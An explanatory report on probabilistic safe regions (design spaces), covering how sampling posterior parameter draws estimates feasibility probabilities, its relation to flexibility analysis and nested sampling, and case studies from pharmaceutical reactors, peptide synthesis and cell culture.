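# Stating where a system is safe to operate by sampling uncertain model parameters

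## What a probabilistic safe region is and how sampling finds it

A probabilistic safe region is the set of operating conditions under which a system stays within its limits with at least a stated probability. Engineers calculate it from a mathematical model of the system. They use a probability because they estimate the model's parameters from limited data, and usually a range of values fits the data about equally well. Drug makers call the region a probabilistic design space and use it to decide how far they can change the settings of a process without spoiling the product. Nuclear engineers face a similar problem with reactor accidents, which they study by simulation, and AI developers have begun to borrow parts of the approach.

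In a constructed example, a truck has to stop within 50 metres, which is the specification. The truck's speed is the operating condition, d. The friction between tyres and road is a model parameter, θ (theta), meaning a quantity in the model that has to be estimated from data. The model is the textbook formula stopping distance = d² / (2 × 9.81 × θ), with d in metres per second. Brake tests put the friction at 0.70, and the remaining uncertainty follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05.

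With a friction of 0.70, the truck meets the specification at every speed up to 94 km/h. Those speeds form the nominal region, the conditions that pass when every parameter equals its best estimate. At 94 km/h, though, the truck overshoots if the friction is even slightly below 0.70, which has a probability of one half. To be 95% sure of stopping in time, the driver has to slow to about 89 km/h, where the truck overshoots only if the friction is below 0.62.

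The distribution for the friction, centred at 0.70, is the posterior, the probability distribution over parameter values after taking the data into account. To compute it with Bayes' theorem, the analyst starts with a distribution for what seemed plausible before the tests, multiplies it at each value of θ by the probability of the observed data under that value, and rescales the product so that it adds up to one. For most real models the posterior has no simple formula, so the computer generates a long list of parameter values, concentrated where the posterior is high. Each entry, called a draw, describes a version of the system that could be the real one given the data, and sampling methods need only this list.

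Kusumo, Gomoescu and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Approach to Probabilistic Design Space Characterization*, give the general definitions. They collect the specification into a function G(d, θ) with one component for each limit, arranged so that a component of zero or less means that the limit holds. For the truck, G is the stopping distance minus 50. Writing θ_nom for the best estimate, the nominal region is

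D_nom = { d : G(d, θ_nom) ≤ 0 }.

The feasibility probability of a condition d is the share of the posterior for which the specification holds there:

P(d) = probability, over θ from the posterior, that G(d, θ) ≤ 0.

And the probabilistic safe region at reliability level α (alpha) is the set of conditions whose feasibility probability reaches α:

D_α = { d : P(d) ≥ α }.

The function G can be a formula or a simulator that takes an hour to compute a result from a condition and a set of parameter values. When the specification contains several limits, they must all hold in the same draw. This is stricter than requiring each limit to hold separately, because two limits that each hold with probability 0.95 can hold together with a probability as low as 0.90.

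Raising α can only shrink the region. A low α includes conditions that will break the specification, while a high α excludes some that would have been fine. Kusumo and colleagues observe that including bad conditions threatens quality, which gives practitioners reason to be cautious, but leave the choice of α to depend on the process and its risks. All of these probabilities reflect uncertainty about the parameter values (parametric uncertainty) and are calculated on the assumption that the model's equation is right.

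### Flexibility analysis, the older relative

Chemical engineers were studying this question in the 1980s, well before drug makers gave it their own name. They wanted to know how far a plant's surroundings and internal constants could drift before the plant broke one of its limits. Swaney and Grossmann defined a flexibility index in 1985 to measure this. *Flexibility Assessment via Affine Bounds Evaluation* (Narciso, Sachio and Papathanasiou, 2025) describes the index as the size of the largest hyperrectangle, a box with one dimension for each uncertain quantity, that fits inside the space where the plant meets its constraints. The engineer specifies an expected deviation up and down for each quantity, and the box grows outwards from the best estimates in those proportions until it touches a limit. An index of 1 or more means the plant can tolerate all the expected deviations at once.

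In a companion calculation, the flexibility test, the engineer fixes the box beforehand and searches it for the point that performs worst against the limits. If that point meets the limits, so does every other point in the box. Laky, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *An Optimization-Based Framework to Define the Probabilistic Design Space of Pharmaceutical Processes*, trace this line of work to Halemane and Grossmann in 1983.

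Neither calculation involves a probability. A parameter value just inside the box counts fully, and one just outside does not count at all. Pulsipher, Rios and Zavala (2021), in *A Computational Framework for Quantifying and Analyzing System Flexibility*, add two criticisms of boxes. The bounds can be arbitrary, since someone has to supply an upper and a lower one for every parameter, and a box ignores correlation between parameters. If the data rule out two reaction rates being high together, the box still includes the corner where both are high, and the plant has to be safe there too.

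Two stochastic versions of the index, one by Straub and Grossmann and one by Pistikopoulos and Mazzuchi, appeared in 1990. The stochastic index treats the parameters as random variables and adds up their probability density over all the values for which the plant can operate within its constraints. For a single design, this is nearly the feasibility probability defined above, except that operators may adjust valves and heaters once the uncertain quantities are known. A parameter value counts as a success if some adjustment would keep the plant within its constraints. Laky and colleagues leave out this adjustment for drug making, where manufacturers often have little online measurement of quality, so they run the process to the end and test the finished product. Any automatic control is included in the model's equations.

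The statistician John Peterson brought the idea to pharmaceuticals in 2008. Kusumo and colleagues report that he defined a design space as the set of process settings at which the probability of meeting all the product's quality limits, along with other constraints, is above a given threshold. An engineer using this definition has to map that probability across the process settings, rather than compute a single number for a design as with the stochastic index.

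### Two loops

The simplest way to draw the map is Monte Carlo simulation, which replaces an integral that nobody can solve with a count of random draws. Laky and colleagues take the following procedure from García Muñoz and colleagues (2015).

1. Lay a grid of N_d conditions over the range of interest.
2. Draw N_θ sets of parameter values from the posterior.
3. Take the first condition on the grid and run the model there once for each draw. Record a pass if every limit in the specification holds, and a failure otherwise.
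4. Divide the number of passes by N_θ. The quotient is the estimate of the feasibility probability at that condition.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other condition on the grid.
6. Keep the conditions whose estimate is at least α.

The outer loop runs over conditions and the inner loop over parameter draws. The procedure doesn't depend on the shape of the posterior or on the model's internals, so it works with black-box simulators. It also handles curved or disconnected regions without changes, provided the grid is fine enough to detect them.

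The method requires N_d × N_θ model runs. In a hypothetical case with two operating conditions, 50 grid values for each, and 1,000 parameter draws, that is 2,500 × 1,000 = 2.5 million runs, which take 29 days at one second per run. With four operating conditions on the same grid spacing, the count rises to 6.25 billion. Most of the literature on the subject is therefore about avoiding runs. Some researchers fit a surrogate, a fast statistical model trained on the outputs of the slower one. Others, including Kusumo and colleagues, use nested sampling to run the model less often at conditions that are unlikely to be safe.

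The published version of Laky and colleagues' method draws new parameter values at every condition, while Kusumo and colleagues draw one set at the start and use it at every condition. Both methods give valid estimates at each single condition, but only the shared set lets us compare how the system behaves at two different conditions with the same parameter values.

### An example small enough to check by hand

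Kusumo and colleagues illustrate the method with a model of one line. The output s depends on two operating conditions, d1 and d2, each between −1 and 1, and on one parameter:

s = θ·d1² + d2.

The specification requires s to lie between 0.20 and 0.75. The best estimate of θ is 1, and in the better informed of their two scenarios the posterior is normal with that mean and a standard deviation of √0.3, about 0.548. The model, limits and distribution are theirs, but the four conditions worked below were made up for this example.

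The model is simple enough to solve directly for the values of θ that meet the specification. For any nonzero d1, these values lie between (0.20 − d2)/d1² and (0.75 − d2)/d1². The feasibility probability is the probability that the normal distribution assigns to that interval.

| Condition (d1, d2) | s at the best estimate θ = 1 | Values of θ that pass | Feasibility probability |
|---|---|---|---|
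| (0.8, 0) | 0.64 | 0.31 to 1.17 | 0.52 |
| (0.5, 0.2) | 0.45 | 0 to 2.20 | 0.952 |
| (0.4, 0.185) | 0.345 | 0.09 to 3.53 | 0.951 |
| (0.4, 0.445) | 0.605 | −1.53 to 1.91 | 0.951 |

All four conditions lie in the nominal region. The first, (0.8, 0), has an output of 0.64 at the best estimate, below the upper limit of 0.75. But d1² is 0.64 there, so the output changes by 0.64 times any change in θ, and it breaks the limit once θ exceeds 1.17, less than a third of a standard deviation above the mean. The condition's feasibility probability is only 0.52, which the nominal calculation does not show. At (0.5, 0.2), the output changes by only a quarter of the change in θ, and the condition just qualifies for a reliability level of 0.95.

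Where d1 is zero, the parameter drops out of the equation, and the feasibility probability is either 1 or 0, depending only on d2. As d1 moves away from zero, the safe band narrows, and beyond about 0.51 on either side no choice of d2 gives a probability of 0.95. The nominal region covers 27.5% of the square of possible conditions and D_0.95 covers about 10%, so accounting for uncertainty in a single parameter removes nearly two-thirds of the region in this example.

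Better data would recover some of that. If further experiments halved the standard deviation and left the mean at 1, the feasibility probability of (0.8, 0) would rise from 0.52 to 0.73, still far below 0.95. Kusumo and colleagues also consider the opposite case, a posterior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which is wider and, if the true value is 1, centred on the wrong value. To exclude bad conditions under that posterior, they need a high reliability level, such as 0.95, which makes the region small and leaves out many good conditions.

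This example of the two loops uses five made-up draws of θ: 0.3, 0.7, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.7. At (0.8, 0), the model's outputs are 0.19, 0.45, 0.64, 0.83 and 1.09. Only the second and third lie within the limits, so the estimate is 2/5, or 0.4, compared with a true value of 0.52. At (0.5, 0.2), all five draws give outputs within the limits, so the estimate is 1, compared with a true value of 0.952.

### How many draws are enough

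Five draws are too few, and a hundred may be too few as well. The number of passes among N independent draws follows a binomial distribution, so the standard error of the estimated share is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the true feasibility probability. For p = 0.95 and N = 100, the standard error is about 0.022, so an estimate of 0.95 could easily come from a condition whose true probability is 0.93 or 0.97.

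Near the boundary of the region, this determines which conditions are included. The condition (0.5, 0.2) belongs to D_0.95 because its feasibility probability is 0.952, but in about 35% of repetitions, six or more of 100 draws would fail and the procedure would wrongly exclude it. Wrongly including a condition is more worrying, though it happens less often farther from the boundary. A condition with a true feasibility probability of only 0.90 passes in 95 or more of 100 draws, and is therefore included, about 6% of the time. On a map with thousands of conditions, 6% of those with a probability near 0.90 can be a fair number.

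Kusumo and colleagues encountered this sampling error in their own example. They evaluated 3,249 conditions with 100 draws each, which took 324,900 runs of a short equation, and found 331 conditions with an estimated probability of at least 0.95. That is 10.2% of the total and agrees well with the exact area, but a few points fell on the wrong side of the boundary. They note that more draws remove the discrepancy but require proportionally more computation. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of draws, so reducing it from 0.022 to 0.0022 takes 10,000 draws per condition instead of 100.

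If every condition shares the same draws, the errors in the estimates are also correlated. A set with too many low values of θ lowers the estimates along a whole stretch of the boundary. The resulting map is wrong but still looks smooth, without the ragged boundary that would show the sample was small. Repeating the calculation with a second, independent set of draws is a way to check for this, and it takes little computation when the model is fast to run.

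### Requiring success for every plausible value

Many engineers choose a set of parameter values that contains 95% of the posterior probability, and accept a condition only if the specification holds for every value in the set, instead of counting the draws that meet it. Kusumo and colleagues call the result the set-membership counterpart of D_α and remark that people often compute it instead of D_α in practice. This approach is attractive because engineers can use the old flexibility test, which searches for the worst value in the set, instead of simulating hundreds of draws.

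The two regions differ at (0.5, 0.2), which has a feasibility probability of 0.952 but fails the set-membership test. That test requires the condition to pass for every θ in the central 95% interval, which runs from −0.07 to 2.07. At the lower end the output is 0.25 × (−0.07) + 0.2, or about 0.18, which is below the limit of 0.20. The condition fails for values of θ between −0.07 and 0, which have a probability of 0.009, but passes for values between 2.07 and 2.20, outside the interval, which have a probability of 0.011. The feasibility probability includes these outside values, so they offset the failures inside the interval. The set-membership test ignores them and rejects the condition for any failure inside the interval.

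The set-membership region is smaller in this example, covering 9.3% of the square against about 10% for D_0.95. Kusumo and colleagues find that the gap closes as α approaches 1. They also warn that the set engineers commonly use, an ellipsoid around the best estimate, suits normally distributed parameters but can lead to large errors in the region for other distributions.

When the parameters are normally distributed, the ellipsoid also gives a lower bound on the feasibility probability without sampling. Pulsipher and colleagues expand it around the best estimate until it touches a limit, then calculate how much of the distribution it contains. Every value inside passes, so this amount cannot exceed the true feasibility probability. With one parameter, the ellipsoid is an interval centred on the mean. At (0.5, 0.2), the interval can grow from the mean of 1 to cover 0 to 2 before the output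 hits the lower limit. It then contains 0.932 of the posterior, slightly less than the true probability of 0.952. At (0.8, 0), the output hits the upper limit after the interval has grown only slightly, so the bound is 0.25, while the true probability is 0.52. A nearby limit in one direction can therefore make the bound too low to be much use.

### What the 95% covers

The probability that the specification holds everywhere in D_0.95 is generally less than 0.95, because the definition of D_α sets a requirement for each condition separately, not for several conditions together. This matters if a manager uses a map of D_0.95 to let operators move freely inside the region.

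The last two rows of the table show this with two conditions. At (0.4, 0.185) the output is close to the lower limit, and the condition fails when θ is below 0.09. At (0.4, 0.445) the output is close to the upper limit, and the condition fails when θ is above 1.91. Each passes with probability 0.951. No single value of θ makes both fail, so their failure probabilities of 0.049 add up to 0.098, and both pass together with a probability of only about 0.90. The probability that all of D_0.95 passes is also about 0.90, because this example has one parameter with two tails, and the whole region passes whenever θ lies between 0.10 and 1.90. A model with many parameters has many more ways to fail, each affecting a different part of the region, so the probability that the whole region passes can be lower still.

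Statisticians who map pollution and rainfall also face this problem. Bolin and Lindgren (2012), in *Excursion and contour uncertainty regions for latent Gaussian models*, study where an uncertain quantity exceeds a given level, such as where air pollution in the Piemonte region of Italy exceeds the European Union's daily limit. The usual procedure marks every place where the probability of exceeding the level is at least 0.95. They attribute its flaw to multiple testing. When thousands of separate judgements each have up to a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be much higher. They instead select the largest area where, with probability at least 0.95, the level is exceeded everywhere at once. This area is smaller than the one the usual procedure marks.

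*Spatio-temporal exceedance locations and confidence regions* (French and Sain, 2013) constructs an area that contains, with a known confidence, the entire true exceedance region, where the uncertain field exceeds a given level. This suits cases where exceeding the level is dangerous, as with ozone or heavy metals, because everywhere outside the area is then clear of danger at once with that confidence. The method simulates many versions of the field that agree with the data, finds the exceedance region in each, and sets the threshold for declaring a place clear so strictly that only 5% of the versions contain an exceedance anywhere in the cleared area.

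Both methods use Gaussian models, in which normal distributions describe the uncertain field. *Calculating Probabilistic Excursion Sets and Related Quantities Using excursions* (Bolin and Lindgren, 2016) presents software for such models in R. The idea also extends easily to parameter draws, provided that all conditions share the same draws. The results form a table of passes and failures, with a row for each draw and a column for each condition. The share of passes in a column estimates the feasibility probability at that condition. To find the whole region, the analyst ranks the conditions from safest to least safe, adds them one at a time, and strikes out every draw that fails at the condition just added. The analyst stops before the share of surviving draws falls below 0.95. Fresh draws at every condition would make this impossible, because no draw would be tested at more than one condition.

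The set-membership region has the same property without any extra work. By construction, every condition in the region passes if θ lies in the chosen 95% set. Since θ lies in that set with probability 0.95, all the conditions pass together with probability at least 0.95. The stricter test excludes part of D_0.95, including the condition (0.5, 0.2), but in return it gives a guarantee for the region as a whole.

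Someone who will pick one operating condition and stay there needs only the pointwise figure for that condition. If the system will move between conditions, it may need the stronger guarantee, depending on what kind of quantity θ is.

### A parameter that varies and a parameter that nobody knows

Kusumo and colleagues let θ stand for physical constants, regression coefficients, or disturbances. The same mathematics applies to all three, although they are very different things on the factory floor.

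In a hypothetical example, a factory uses a setting with a feasibility probability of 0.95 for 100 runs. If θ is a disturbance that takes a new value in every run, such as the moisture of the raw material, about 5 of the runs fail, and the probability that none fails is 0.6%. If θ is instead a physical constant that the laboratory has measured imprecisely, its value is the same in every run, so all 100 runs pass with a probability of 95% and all 100 fail with a probability of 5%. The expected number of failures is 5 in both cases, so we cannot distinguish them by the feasibility probability alone.

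An unknown constant and a varying disturbance call for different remedies. If a parameter is constant but unknown, and nothing else in the process varies, then once the first run at a setting passes, later runs there will pass too. More measurement can in principle remove the uncertainty entirely. Measuring the distribution of a varying disturbance, such as the moisture in a raw material, doesn't stop it from varying, so the factory has to buy drier material, control the moisture, or accept the failures.

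Whether θ varies between runs or is an unknown constant also matters for whole regions. If θ varies afresh from run to run, and nobody chooses the operating condition based on its current value, at least 95% of runs succeed in the long run anywhere in D_0.95, so the pointwise probability is enough. If θ is an unknown constant, there is a 10% chance in the small example that some part of D_0.95 is bad and stays bad. A region that holds as a whole is then useful for a factory that moves around within it.

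Most real systems have some parameters that vary between runs and others that are fixed but not known exactly, so a single probability combines two quantities. The first is the failure rate, which is the share of runs that fail because of the varying parameters. The second is the confidence, given the unknown parameters, that this rate is acceptably low. For example, a hypothetical machine A fails in exactly 5% of its runs, and its owner knows this. Machine B either never fails or always fails, with probabilities of 95% and 5%. Both have a feasibility probability of 0.95, but which one is acceptable depends on the failure rate allowed and the confidence required. If at most 1% of runs may fail and the owner wants 95% confidence that the machine meets this limit, only B qualifies. If up to 10% of runs may fail but the owner wants 99% confidence, only A qualifies.

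Pharma Manufacturing's *What Your ICH Q8 Design Space Needs* (2010) recommends judging a design space by a multivariate predictive distribution, which is a joint forecast of all the quality measurements on a future product. This forecast combines the two kinds of uncertainty. It is the right basis for a decision about the next batch, for which A and B are equally good, but it is less useful to someone responsible for the next thousand batches.

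A tolerance interval specifies separately the share of future results it should contain, for example 99%, and the confidence that it does so, for example 95%. *A Method for Finding a Design Space as Linear Combinations* (2023) applies tolerance intervals to biopharmaceutical processes. It compares the acceptance limits with the ends of the interval, whereas a simpler analysis would compare them with the predicted mean. The mean is a poor guide because a process whose mean is exactly on a limit breaks that limit in about half of its runs.

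Sampling can also separate uncertainty about the unknown constants from the effect of varying disturbances, but this requires a third loop. For each condition, the computer draws many sets of the unknown constants, and for each set it simulates many runs with varying disturbances. The share of runs that fail gives one possible failure rate for the condition, and the share of sets with a low enough failure rate gives the confidence. With 2,500 conditions, 1,000 sets of constants per condition and 1,000 runs per set, this takes 2.5 billion model evaluations.

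## Drug manufacturing: the design space of a chemical reactor

A drug company that wants to change how it makes an approved medicine usually needs the regulator's permission. The company can get that permission in advance for a range of operating conditions, called a design space, by proposing the range and presenting evidence for the regulator to assess. Under EMA's *ICH guideline Q8 (R2) on pharmaceutical development* (2017), working inside the approved space does not count as a change to the process, but moving outside it does and normally starts a new approval procedure.

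EMA is the European Medicines Agency. ICH is the International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug makers from several regions agree on technical guidelines such as Q8, which took effect in Europe in 2006. Q8 defines a design space as the combinations of material properties and process settings "demonstrated to provide assurance of quality". Manufacturers call the settings "process parameters", but in this report they are operating conditions, and "parameter" always means an uncertain quantity θ inside the model.

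The definition refers to combinations because settings interact. EMA accepts ranges that a company found by varying one setting at a time, but does not regard a collection of such ranges as a design space. The model from the previous section, s = θ·d1² + d2, where s must stay between 0.20 and 0.75, shows why. Suppose θ = 1 and an experimenter starts at (0, 0.5). If she varies only d1, the product passes from −0.5 to 0.5, and if she varies only d2, it passes from 0.20 to 0.75. But at (0.5, 0.75), which is within both ranges, s is 1.0 and the product fails.

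The definition doesn't specify a probability. A company can describe its design space with simple ranges or with a mathematical model, and doesn't have to find the conditions at which the product starts to fail. John Peterson is the statistician who brought the probabilistic definition to the industry. In 2010, then at GlaxoSmithKline, he complained in Pharma Manufacturing that presentations and articles on design space paid little attention to the words "assurance of quality", which raise the obvious question of how much assurance.

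### Overlapping means

The usual practice at the time was to run a designed experiment, fit a regression equation to the average of each quality measurement, and plot the settings at which each average met its limit. The area where all the plots overlapped became the design space. Peterson objected that this area is too large. Batches vary around their average even at the same settings, so an average within the limits does not mean that the next batch will be within them.

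The effect grows with the number of limits. Consider a hypothetical product with four independent, normally distributed quality measurements. At one setting well inside the overlap, the average of each measurement is one standard deviation inside its limit. Each measurement then meets its limit in 84% of batches, but all four do so in only 0.84⁴, or about 50%, so about half the batches fail.

Peterson replaced the averages with a forecast of the next batch. This leads to the region D_α of the previous section, with the uncertain quantities including batch-to-batch disturbances such as differences in raw material or humidity.

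He applied the method to an early-stage chemical synthesis with four settings: temperature, pressure, catalyst loading and reaction time. The specification limited an isomer of the starting material to 0.15%, an isomer of the product to 2% and another impurity to 3.5%, and required a purity above 95%. The best settings had only about a 60% to 70% chance of meeting all four limits, so the process had no design space at a reliability level of 0.95. A plot of averages cannot show this because it contains no probabilities.

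Peterson also reported that Stockdale and Cheng analyzed the same data further and found that the better settings would reach 95% or more with a larger experiment and 30% less process variation. The larger experiment would narrow the posterior, and the reduction in variation would have to come from changes to the process.

For companies without Bayesian software, he described a substitute for the posterior called the parametric bootstrap. The analyst fits the model to the real data, uses the fitted model to simulate artificial results, and refits the model to them. Repeating the simulation and refitting perhaps 10,000 times produces 10,000 sets of parameter values, whose spread reflects how uncertain the parameters are given the data. The simple form of this method makes the spread slightly too narrow, and so the design space slightly too large.

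### Nested sampling

Mapping such a region on a grid uses most of the model runs on conditions where nobody would want to operate. Kusumo and colleagues spread 3,249 conditions evenly over their small example, and 2,025 of them had a feasibility probability below 0.25 under the wider of the two posteriors.

To avoid this waste, they adapted nested sampling, which John Skilling introduced in 2004 for a different calculation in Bayesian statistics. Their version works as follows.

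1. Scatter a number of conditions, called live points, over the range of interest. Estimate the feasibility probability of each one, using the same set of parameter draws throughout.
2. Find the live point with the lowest feasibility probability.
3. Draw an ellipsoid around all the live points, enlarge it a little, and choose some new conditions at random inside it. The default is eight.
4. Estimate the feasibility probability of the new conditions. One that does better than the worst live point takes its place, and the displaced point goes into a separate list together with its probability. Discard new conditions that do no better.
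5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every live point has a feasibility probability of at least α.

The live points start out spread everywhere and gradually gather in the safe region. By the end they sample it densely, and the displaced points show how the probability falls off outside it.

The published comparison tested nested sampling against quasi-random sampling, which spreads points more evenly than chance would. Each method used about 320,000 model runs, with 100 parameter draws per condition. Nested sampling found 500 conditions with a feasibility probability of at least 0.95, and quasi-random sampling found 247. Kusumo and colleagues write that quasi-random sampling would need three to four times as many samples to match this density. That ratio holds if we count only the 1,862 points that nested sampling kept. Nested sampling also used model runs on about 1,360 proposals that it discarded,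 so the gain per run is about twofold.

The advantage was smaller with the narrower posterior, where nested sampling found 500 such conditions and quasi-random sampling found 331. Kusumo and colleagues report 369,200 runs for each method, but the quasi-random conditions account for only 324,900 runs. If the lower number is right for quasi-random sampling, nested sampling found only about a third more good conditions per run.

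The gain here is only twofold, but it depends on how small the safe region is. When 500 live points are spread evenly, replacing the worst one with a better one shrinks the area they occupy by about one part in 500, so about e^(−k/500) of the area is left after k replacements. Under the wider posterior, D_0.95 covers 7.6% of the square, so shrinking to a region of that size should take about 1,290 replacements. The actual run made 1,362.

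If a safe region covered only one ten-thousandth of the range, scattering points evenly until 500 landed inside would mean testing about 5 million conditions. Nested sampling would need about 4,600 replacements. If half of its proposals succeeded, as they did in the small example, it would test fewer than 10,000 conditions in total. Safe regions this small are more likely when a process has many settings, although good proposals may also be harder to find in such processes.

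If the safe region consists of separate pieces, the live points may all gather in one of them, and Kusumo and colleagues give no guarantee that the algorithm finds the rest. They suggest using a larger ellipsoid or more proposals per round to reduce the risk of missing pieces. If no condition reaches α, the stopping rule is never met, and the user has to notice that the worst live point has stopped improving.

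### The Suzuki coupling

Kusumo and colleagues first tested the method on a continuous stirred tank, a reactor that chemicals flow through without interruption. The model had five uncertain rate constants, and the two operating conditions were the ratio of two ingredients in the feed and the average time material spends in the tank. Raising the number of parameter draws from 100 to 1,000 smoothed the map's contours but otherwise changed it little, and it increased the computing time from about two minutes to 18.

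Laky and colleagues had studied this reactor with optimisation methods based on the flexibility test, which search for the worst parameter value instead of drawing many. Those methods were at least ten times faster than nested sampling when they used a local solver, which stops at the first value that is worse than those around it. A local solver can miss a worse value elsewhere and so approve a condition that should fail. With a global solver, which searches everywhere, the methods were no longer faster than nested sampling. The optimisation methods also compute the stricter set-membership region instead of D_α.

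The second reactor was more demanding. It used a Suzuki coupling, which joins two organic molecules using a palladium catalyst, to make an intermediate for a drug. One starting material can also react with itself to form an unwanted double molecule. The model follows 17 chemical species through 12 reactions in a closed batch. Three of the reactions also run backwards and the model treats one as instantaneous, which leaves 14 reaction rates to specify.

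Each rate depends on temperature and on a constant factor. Kusumo and colleagues treated the 14 factors as uncertain and gave each a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15% of its best estimate. They assumed these distributions rather than deriving them from data, and they used the same 15% for every reaction.

| Operating condition | Range studied |
|---|---|
| Batch duration | 75 to 300 minutes |
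| Catalyst, per mole of the second starting material | 0.001 to 0.003 moles |
| Temperature | 22 to 64 °C |
| Oxygen in the gas above the liquid | 10 to 250 parts per million |

The specification set two limits at the end of the batch. For each mole of the second starting material, at most 0.001 moles could remain unreacted, and the double molecule had to stay below 0.0015 moles. The reliability level was 0.85, lower than the 0.95 of the other examples, so at the edge of the region the product fails the specification for 15% of the plausible parameter values.

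With 10,000 live points and 1,000 parameter draws, the calculation took 14.1 million model runs and about four and a half days on a single processor core. A coarser version with 5,000 live points and 200 draws took 1.4 million runs and about nine hours. The computer stopped testing a proposal as soon as its remaining draws could no longer lift it above the worst live point, but this reduced the number of runs by only about 3%.

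Nested sampling itself probably saved little in this case. Without the shortcut, the larger calculation would have taken 14.5 million runs, or 14,544 conditions at 1,000 runs each. Of these conditions, 10,000 were starting points and 4,544 were proposals. A proposal had to replace each starting point below 0.85, so at most 4,544 starting points were below 0.85 and at least 54% were already good enough. If the starting points were evenly spread, the safe region covers more than half of the range studied, and an even scatter would have found 10,000 good conditions in at most about 18,000 tries.

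Mapping the nominal region took only one run per condition, for a total of 12,680 runs in under seven minutes. But some conditions in this region had a feasibility probability of only 10% to 20%. An engineer who relied on this map could choose a setting at which the product fails for at least 80% of plausible sets of reaction rates.

A condition close to a single limit usually has a feasibility probability of about one half or more, like the truck at 94 km/h. The probability can be much lower when a condition is close to two limits, even though it passes at the best estimate, because a draw that moves the product away from one limit may push it over the other, and few draws satisfy both.

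These probabilities describe what the model predicts under an assumed uncertainty. Earlier experiments had checked the model's rate constants, but Kusumo and colleagues collected no new data to test the region itself. They warn that the probabilities could mislead if the model's equations are badly wrong.

### A peptide with thirteen experiments

Laboratory work can limit a study more than computing time does. In *Probabilistic design spaces from small DoEs* (designs of experiments, or planned sets of experimental runs), Overgaard, Papadakis and colleagues (2026) studied acylation, a step in making a long-acting peptide drug at Novo Nordisk. A single reaction can take up to 17 hours. Acylation attaches a water-repelling side chain to the peptide, but the side chain can also attach at the wrong place or at both the right and wrong places, and the product slowly degrades.

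The operating conditions were pH, from 10.5 to 12.5, and temperature, from −3 to 10 °C. The product had to contain at most 2% water-repelling impurities and be at least 70% pure. The model consisted of seven differential equations with four uncertain reaction rates.

Overgaard and colleagues calculated a quantile for each limit instead of the probability of meeting it. For a reliability level of 0.975, the quantile is the value that the limit function G stays at or below with probability 0.975. If the quantile is zero or less, the condition meets the limit at the required level. This test gives the same answer as the feasibility probability for that limit, but the quantile also measures how far the condition is from the boundary.

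The truck from the previous section illustrates the difference. Its probability of stopping within 50 metres is above 0.9999 at 80 km/h and higher still at 70 km/h, so the two probabilities are almost indistinguishable. The 95% quantile of its stopping distance, however, is about 41 metres at 80 km/h and 31 metres at 70 km/h, which leaves margins of 9 and 19 metres. A computer searching for the boundary can use these margins to calculate which way to go and how far.

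To calculate the quantiles with little computation, Overgaard and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to the output of their reaction model. This statistical surrogate gives a normal distribution for each prediction, narrow near the points used to fit it and wider elsewhere. Its inputs were the pH, the temperature and the four reaction rates. If the logarithms of the rates are normally distributed, a formula gives the mean and standard deviation of G at any pH and temperature. Adding 1.96 standard deviations to the mean gives the 0.975 quantile if G is roughly normal.

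They trained this surrogate in three phases. In the first, they ran the model near the estimated boundary of the safe region. In the second, they fitted the largest rectangle inside the region and ran the model where the rectangle touched the boundary, since those points limit how far operators can move. In the third, they looked for the highest yield. The whole procedure took 210 model runs. They needed 62,500 runs to map the nominal region on a fine grid, and that map ignored the uncertainty in the rates.

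The largest rectangle was centred near pH 11.8 and 1.6 °C and covered about 18% of the range studied. A rectangle centred on the highest yield, near pH 11.7 and 0.5 °C, was less than half as large. A company that aims for the highest yield therefore leaves its operators less room for error.

Choosing experiments near the points where the rectangle touches the boundary reduced the laboratory work. Overgaard and colleagues began with five experiments, the minimum for fitting the rates, and added others one at a time. The rectangle's size settled after 13 experiments, 28% fewer than the 18 in the conventional plan. Because a settled size can still be wrong, they compared their region with the nominal region from the same reaction model and found that it lay inside, as it should. This comparison tests the surrogate, but testing the chemistry would require new experiments.

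#### Separate limits and independent rates

Overgaard and colleagues require each of the two limits to hold separately with a probability of 0.975, which guarantees only that both hold together with a probability of at least 0.95. With four limits, as in Peterson's example, each would have to hold with a probability of 0.9875 to give the same guarantee.

Separate limits are useful in practice because they show which limit stops the region from growing. But readers cannot compare a space "at 0.975" from this study directly with D_0.975 as Kusumo and colleagues define it. The peptide region contains D_0.975 and lies within D_0.95.

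The study also assumes that the logarithms of the four rates are normally distributed and independent. At pH 11.5 and 2.5 °C, their standard deviations range from 0.03 for attachment at the wrong place to 0.96 for the breakdown of the side chain in water. If these are natural logarithms, the first rate is known to within about 3% and the second only to within a factor of 2.6. Because the uncertainties differ this much, the uniform 15% in the Suzuki study seems to have been chosen for convenience.

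Independence is harder to justify, because experimenters usually estimate several parameters from the same measurements, and an error in one can then offset an error in another. Yewale, Yuan and Benyahia (2025), in *Robust pharmaceutical tableting process through combined probabilistic design space and flexibility analysis*, found this in a model of how tablet strength depends on porosity and on how long the powder has mixed with a lubricant, which makes tablets easier to eject but weaker. Two parameters, one for the strength of an unlubricated tablet without pores and one for how fast strength changes with porosity, had a strong negative correlation in the posterior. A higher value of the first fits the data almost as well if the second is lower.

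Yewale and colleagues kept this correlation by drawing whole sets of parameter values from the posterior. They then used nested sampling with 500 live points and 100 draws to find the conditions at which a tablet's strength lies between 2 and 6 megapascals with probability of at least 0.95.

Ignoring a correlation can make a region either too small or too large. In a constructed example, two parameters each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is −0.9. If the output depends on their sum, its standard deviation is 0.45, but an analyst who assumes independence calculates 1.41 and rejects good conditions. If the output depends on their difference, the true standard deviation is 1.95, but the analyst still calculates 1.41 and accepts bad conditions. Without the correlations between the peptide rates, we cannot tell which error applies to that study.

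### Living cells and eighteen flasks

Biologists who grow cells to produce antibodies often lack equations like the ones that chemists trusted in the reactor studies, and each experiment takes many days. In *Probabilistic Design Space Identification for Upstream Bioprocesses under Limited Data Availability*, Chiplunkar, Mohamad Pauzi and colleagues (2025) tried to map a design space using 18 cultures of hamster ovary cells in 30-millilitre flasks.

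On the fifth day of each culture, they set the temperature to 32, 34 or 36.5 °C and the osmolality, a measure of dissolved salts and other particles, to one of three levels. They ran two cultures at each of the nine combinations, which made up the 18. They measured the antibody yield and the ratio of host cell protein, an impurity from the cells, to antibody. The specification required a yield of at least 1.25 and a ratio of at most 0.25. These limits were the averages in the data, so they served to demonstrate the method and were not medical requirements.

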